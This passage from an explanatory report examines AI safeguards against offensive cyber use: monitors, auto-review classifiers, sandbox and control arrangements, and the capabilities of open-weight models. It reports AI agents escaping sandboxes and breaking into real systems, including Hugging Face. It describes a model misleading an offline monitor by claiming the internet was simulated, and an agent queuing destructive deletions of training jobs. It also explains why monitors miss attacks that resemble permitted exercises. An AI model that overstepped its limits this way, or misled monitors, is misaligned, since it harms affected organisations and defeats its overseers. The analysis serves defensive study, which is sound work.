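Claude Code's equivalent, auto mode, reviews much more of what happens inside the project. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files, and edit those in the project, without review. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, the kind a user could type into a terminal. The agent needs a shell command to open the picture in the printing program, so the classifier would normally check each attempt. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier is supposed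 to judge what the script does.

| | Codex auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it checks | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary | Most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project |
| What it receives | User messages, visible updates, relevant commands and results | User messages and the agent's tool calls |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session |
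| At the limit | The agent's turn ends | The user takes over approvals |

The classifier could still let an agent build an entire exploit without blocking any step. Its default rules cover actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running untrusted code and interfering with shared systems. A tester who crashes a private copy of a program does none of these. Anthropic intends auto mode to stop the agent from doing harm its user wouldn't expect, and uses separate request classifiers to stop users from harming others.

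Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from the classifier so that they can't sway it toward a bad decision. It also withholds the results of commands, which might contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier got worse at catching agents that overstepped. But without them, if the agent connects to a server the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the server's name came from a reliable file or the agent made it up.

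The classifier works in two stages to limit false alarms. A fast filter first flags or passes each action, and a slower check with written reasoning then examines the flagged ones. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4% of them.

The second check also cleared more actions it should have stopped. On 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. The classifier could make the same mistake in a security test by treating permission to attack the staging host as permission to use any credentials the agent finds there.

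The programmer Simon Willison objected in March 2026 that AI-based protection is inherently unpredictable, and preferred a sandbox that limits files and network connections by fixed rules. OpenAI similarly says auto-review should complement a well-designed sandbox. Fixed rules are the better choice wherever someone can write them in advance. But they can't distinguish a request to test a server from a request to wreck it if both go to the same address, so a monitor that can read the request is still useful.

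### Replaying the 2026 incidents

After the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their monitors on the records to see what the monitors would have caught. OpenAI reports that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. It calls this result preliminary, and says the same of the hundredfold drop in attacks on infrastructure that it found when using its production harness and instructions. Its report doesn't include the number of runs or how often auto-review would have interrupted harmless work.

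OpenAI also says its current monitor of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The warning would have helped only if staff had then stopped the run, which they didn't do after the alert in June. OpenAI's newer rule on pausing runs makes it more likely that staff would stop one.

Anthropic gives more detail. It tested several monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July.

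| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitor for sandbox escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Fable 5's request classifiers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
| Offline monitor, which reads records afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions, probably missing the incident | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Flagged, but probably only because the model described the harm |

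The request classifiers got a perfect score, but they reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so they would have stopped a properly run test as well. When Anthropic scored the actions without the instructions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each run, many from before the model reached the internet. They recognized hacking, which was the assigned task, and Anthropic doesn't use them in these tests because they flag so much.

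Auto mode had the opposite problem with the research model. Anthropic had told it not to block the intended activities of a hacking exercise, and this run looked unusually similar to an ordinary exercise. The instruction allowed legitimate work, but it may also have allowed most of the attack.

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated statements that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. With the research model, the reasoning revealed the incident, and the monitor flagged nothing in the commands or their results. A company probably needs one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that doesn't.

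### What a replay leaves out

These replays use runs that investigators already know went wrong, so they measure how much a monitor catches but not how much harmless work it stops. A monitor that blocked every action would score perfectly. The choice of runs also favors newer monitors. Anthropic built its live monitor in response to these incidents, so it would be alarming if the monitor missed them, but catching them doesn't show that it would catch the next incident, which may look different.

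A recorded agent also can't react to being blocked, though in a live run a block would change the actions that follow. Anthropic therefore restarted a limited number of runs from the point of a block. Opus 4.7 generally gave up attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. This led Anthropic to think that auto mode would have broadly succeeded, but it did not test how often the model might have got through.

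A trial that fixes the test in advance avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what behavior the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

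The testers' own code was not at risk, so they may have been more careless than usual, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's data from real use. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

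Auto mode has also stopped actions in live use. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. This is better evidence than a replay that the system can prevent damage, but the agent was mishandling ordinary work, and the trial didn't test exploit development either.

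Anthropic now has a live monitor for hacking tests. It looks for agents that aggressively probe their sandbox or unexpectedly reach the internet. When it finds one, according to Anthropic, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Before the incidents, the company watched some high-risk tests as they ran but generally checked only a sample of records afterwards.

### False alarms among 481 million records

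Serious incidents are so rare that even an accurate monitor can bury them in false alarms. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, a first scan went through roughly 481 million transcripts looking for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It sent 9.2 million of them to a second stage, in which Claude reviewed each one:

9.2 million ÷ 481 million ≈ 1.9%

The second stage found nothing as serious as the four known incidents, which involved seven runs. If each run is one transcript, those runs make up about one in every 69 million transcripts.

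The 9.2 million weren't all false alarms, because the first scan looked only for internet access, which many tasks legitimately use. But suppose the second stage had wrongly flagged 0.4% of them, the rate at which auto mode blocks harmless actions:

9.2 million × 0.004 = 36,800 false alarms

At ten minutes each, one person would need about 6,100 hours to check them, or roughly three years of full-time work. Even if the monitor also caught all seven real runs, it would raise more than 5,000 false alarms for each one. Applied to all 481 million transcripts, the same error rate would produce 1.9 million false alarms. To keep false alarms down to 100, the second stage could wrongly flag only about one in 92,000 of the transcripts it checks.

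Small error rates also add up within a session. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 220 actions is 1 − 0.996²²⁰, or about 59%. This is tolerable in auto mode because a blocked agent usually finds another way to continue. A monitor that ends the task and calls a person, like Anthropic's live monitor, needs a far lower false-alarm rate.

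A longer session can also give the monitor more chances to catch an attack. If a monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions and an attack needs three of them, the chance of missing all three is only about 0.5%, again assuming independent errors. In practice, the errors often have a common cause. A monitor that misclassifies an attack as a permitted exercise will probably do the same at the next step, which may be why auto mode let through 93% of the research model's actions.

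OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents has produced a more manageable number of alerts. In five months it covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day, according to IT Brief UK. Many came from deliberate tests, and no real session triggered the highest level. The alert count doesn't measure how much the monitor missed. It flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but it could have missed others that employees didn't notice either.

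### Telling a test from an attack

Repairing the printing program and exploiting it involve many of the same commands, but the records differ over a whole session. The developer changes the program until the picture no longer crashes it, while the agent building an exploit usually leaves the program alone and changes the picture. Each successful version gives the agent more control, until it can run a command. A session monitor could recognize this progression.

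Recognizing an exploit still isn't enough to identify an attack. A maintainer who tries variations of the picture against a new patch would leave both patterns in one record, and a researcher preparing a report for GitHub might leave a record identical to an attacker's.

The signs are clearer once the agent acts on someone's system. OpenAI says it continued to block certain activities in GPT-5.5's verified tier, including stealing credentials, hiding from defenders, keeping long-term access to a machine, deploying malware and exploiting third-party systems. Ordinary debugging involves none of these, but some authorized tests involve several because the client wants to know whether its defenders would notice a real intruder.

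OpenAI defines cyber abuse to include dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorization, or beyond the authorization given. A record of commands rarely shows whether any of these conditions applies. A monitor that has the written scope can at least check whether each server the agent contacts is on the permitted list, which is much easier than inferring the user's intent. This check would catch the tester's agent using the storage credentials.

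### Records that customers don't want kept

Monitoring an account over time requires records, and many security customers would rather the provider kept none. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. For a penetration tester, this reduces the risk that a break-in at the AI provider would expose a client's secrets.

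The conflict is mild for a monitor that checks single actions, because the provider can delete the text as soon as the check is done. A session monitor needs the record until the session ends. The provider must keep records much longer to link sessions over several weeks or to investigate an incident that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic found some of the break-ins by its own models months after they happened, and could do so only because it had kept the transcripts.

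Providers have mostly chosen to keep records when they relax their refusals. OpenAI approves Trusted Access and zero data retention separately. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.4-Cyber, a Locked-Down AI Model for Cyber Defense* reported that OpenAI might further limit its more permissive models where it has less visibility, including for customers with zero data retention. Anthropic requires most verified users to accept data retention.

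If a provider kept only the monitor's verdicts, it could identify accounts with an unusual number of alarms, but an investigator could not tell whether those alarms were justified.

Customers can also keep the records themselves, because Codex can send a log of prompts, approval decisions, command results and blocked connections to a company's own security systems. At OpenAI, when security software reports that Codex has done something odd on an employee's computer, another AI agent reads the log to work out what the employee asked for and passes its analysis to the security team. A testing firm could use the same arrangement to supervise its staff and their agents without leaving its clients' secrets with the provider. But if the firm itself is planning an attack, no one outside it has the logs.

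## When the user controls the model and the machine

Refusals, sandboxes, target restrictions and logs work only while someone other than the attacker controls them. A testing firm that keeps its own logs, for example, can delete them. Who controls each safeguard depends on where the model runs and where its commands run.

### Three arrangements

A provider can run both the model and the environment, as OpenAI does with the cloud version of Codex. Someone who asks that agent to exploit the photo-printing program does not control the machine where the exploit runs. The provider can refuse the request, cut off the network, read every command and stop the session.

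With Claude Code or the local version of Codex, the provider runs the model but the commands run on the user's own computer. The provider still receives everything the model reads and writes, so it can refuse requests and watch for misuse. But the sandbox and network rules are on the user's machine, so the user can turn them off. The provider also has trouble telling what the agent is connected to, since a server the user describes as a test copy could be the printing company's live website.

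A user who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware controls the whole system. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that monitoring, classifiers and account bans all require control over access to the model, and that people who have the weights can often easily reverse its refusal training. The developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

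| Control | Hosted model, hosted environment | Hosted model, user's computer | Open-weight model, user's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Survives; only the provider can switch it off | Survives; only the provider can switch it off | The user can remove it |
| Sandbox | Survives; the provider can switch it off | Optional; the user can switch it off | Optional; the user can switch it off |
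| Target limit | Survives if the provider filters the network; the provider can lift it | The user controls the network filter; the provider can only refuse or close the account | The user sets it and can lift it |
| Monitoring | Survives for text and commands; the provider can switch it off | Survives for what passes through the model; the user can switch off local review | Only the user can run it or switch it off |

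Some products don't fit neatly into one column. For example, customers of the cloud version of Codex can turn on internet access, and a company that hosts open-weight models could filter its customers' requests. But a customer refused by one host can try another or run the model privately.

### How well open-weight models exploit flaws

AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks in areas such as web exploitation, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

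AISI's long exercise simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking even when it was new. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence, partly because it can't tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long task.

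The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run of the long exercise cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus, which partly makes up for its lower success rate.

AISI cautioned that its results didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large improvements Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought in the spring. In July, open-weight models still seemed some way behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, covered a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the long exercise on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench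 it achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models averaged 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August. When Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench, the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. On this benchmark, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced the latter. But by September, Mythos 5.1 was far ahead of both.

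GLM-5.3 was further behind on complete attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

Two other companies found smaller gaps. Vals, which evaluates AI models, had agents try to break into two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives and a restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol met 81%. In the harder scenario, where agents had to move from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek met 21 of 31 objectives and GPT-6 Sol met 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek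 and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

The security company A Security tested models on web applications with planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The test didn't include Anthropic's models. Each model worked inside A Security's own four-agent system, which may have done some of the planning that weaker models find difficult. DeepSeek also strayed from its assigned lead more often than the others, on at least 4.5% of leads. Straying hardly matters to an attacker, but an honest tester who runs the model privately has to set the limits on targets that a provider might otherwise enforce.

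Estimates of open-weight models' overall lag vary with the tests used. The Straits Times reports that CAISI's parent agency put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading US systems on cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index to estimate a lag of six to seven months for the same model. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, but that figure is for general ability, and open-weight models may lag further in hacking.

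### Ten minutes after a patch

Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the OCaml compiler, wrote that a mere rumor of a bug could now lead to an exploit. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, quotes Madhavapeddy's account of what happened after developers shared a security patch for discussion. Attempts to exploit a flaw normally took a few days to appear, so releasing the fix within a week or two was reasonable. This time, Madhavapeddy's website began receiving probes within about ten minutes. He concluded that automated systems were monitoring public code repositories.

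0dev's *AI Coding Agents Can Now Weaponize Bug Rumors Within Minutes* links the ten-minute attempts to agents running models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the passage Willison quotes doesn't name a model, and a website's owner can't normally tell from a probe what wrote it. 0dev documents a different use of DeepSeek, by Madhavapeddy, who generated an exploit with it after Claude Fable refused. If that account is right, the refusal delayed a maintainer but didn't prevent the exploit. An attacker could have switched models just as easily.

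### The rise in attacks since September

On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were taking automated tools designed for authorized testing and combining them with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents.

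The attacks were mostly simple. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes tools that look for systems exposed to the internet and quickly try weak passwords. The NCSC said attackers were exploiting weaknesses left by years of neglected maintenance, not new memory flaws or even known flaws that organizations had failed to patch. So far, then, little of the reported rise comes from the exploit development that refusals are meant to prevent.

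Resold access also weakens controls on hosted models. The provider can still refuse requests and monitor what the model does, but it has checked the account holder's identity, not the attacker's. If the provider closes the account, the attacker can buy access to another.

The NCSC's finding doesn't separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access. The rise began soon after GLM-5.3 came out, but free attack tools such as Artex and Cairn also appeared in 2026, so either the model or the tools could have contributed.

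### Whether delay is worth its cost

Some people argue that once open-weight models are nearly as capable as hosted ones, restricting the hosted models mainly burdens defenders. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made a version of this argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few closed-model companies. Lawfare agrees with warnings that "the genie is out of the bottle", because freely available models are already very useful for attacks.

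The best evidence for this view is the short lag and the trouble that refusals cause defenders. When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's responders, the company used open-weight models to fight off the intrusion, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals gain most from agents they can run privately, because one person could supervise a team of them through every stage of an intrusion. If so, restricting a stronger hosted model leaves much of the danger in place.

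Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has questioned how much danger the delay prevented. In early October, Lambert argued that even publishing Mythos Preview's weights in April would have accelerated existing trends, not caused a disaster, since little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of critical flaw disclosures and reported hacks followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* at the end of the month, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

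The case for delay is that defenders can use the strongest models before attackers get anything similar. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI also considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking at the time of its tests.

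A study summarized by Mediafax tried to measure the head start. It compared 13 companies in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic had excluded. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per company each month, and their own security teams went from finding about 4 a month to 32. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, the gain was only about 40%. That comparison is probably fairer, but Anthropic chose the participants, so the model may not account for all of even this difference. The study also counted disclosures, which don't protect users until someone writes a patch and they install it.

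jyn, in *a year to fix security*, accepts the case for a head start but considers deploying the fixes the hard part. Suppose that open-weight models are five months behind. A software company that waits one month for access, spends two finding and repairing flaws, and has customers who take two more to install the updates has used up the whole lead. The same delay is worth much more to a browser maker that gets the model immediately and can update most users within days.

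Neither side has good evidence about attacks that didn't happen. The case for delay is strongest when open-weight models still lack an ability, such as reliably getting through a browser's defenses, and the right defenders get access early. It is much weaker for work that GLM-5.3 already does well. Refusing that work on a hosted model may still stop an unskilled user who doesn't look elsewhere, but anyone willing to download a different model can get around it.

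### Defenses that work whoever runs the model

A patch protects a system from exploits for the flaw it fixes, whichever model wrote them, but only once users receive the patch. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet shipped. Visiting a malicious page was enough to trigger the exploits.

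Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview produced its first proof of concept from a set of 18 Firefox patches in about 12 minutes and had 13 within 40 minutes. Users can't install an update that quickly if it arrives days after the repair becomes public, so developers need to publish the repair and ship the update as close together as possible. Users can still reduce their risk by installing updates promptly, because an attacker with a working exploit needs time to find and reach them.

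Old flaws are cheap to exploit too. In another Anthropic test that Kumari describes, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a Chrome exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of model time, and it cost $20.40. A fully updated browser would presumably have blocked the exploit.

Unlike patches, mitigations can help against flaws that nobody has reported. They stopped most of Mythos Preview's exploits in ExploitGym, so they probably still offer good protection against open-weight models that are only now reaching its level. Developers will have to strengthen these mitigations as those models improve, mainly by blocking whole routes of attack.

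Patches and mitigations do little to stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen or guessable password. In the NCSC's annual review, 88% of incidents at large organizations began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Stronger logins and fewer exposed systems would make many of these attacks harder, including the simple ones behind the autumn's rise. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in December, the NCSC warns that as frontier models progress, the risks change for every organization. Some older equipment in sectors such as energy was never meant to connect to the internet and is difficult to patch, so its owners may have to isolate it.
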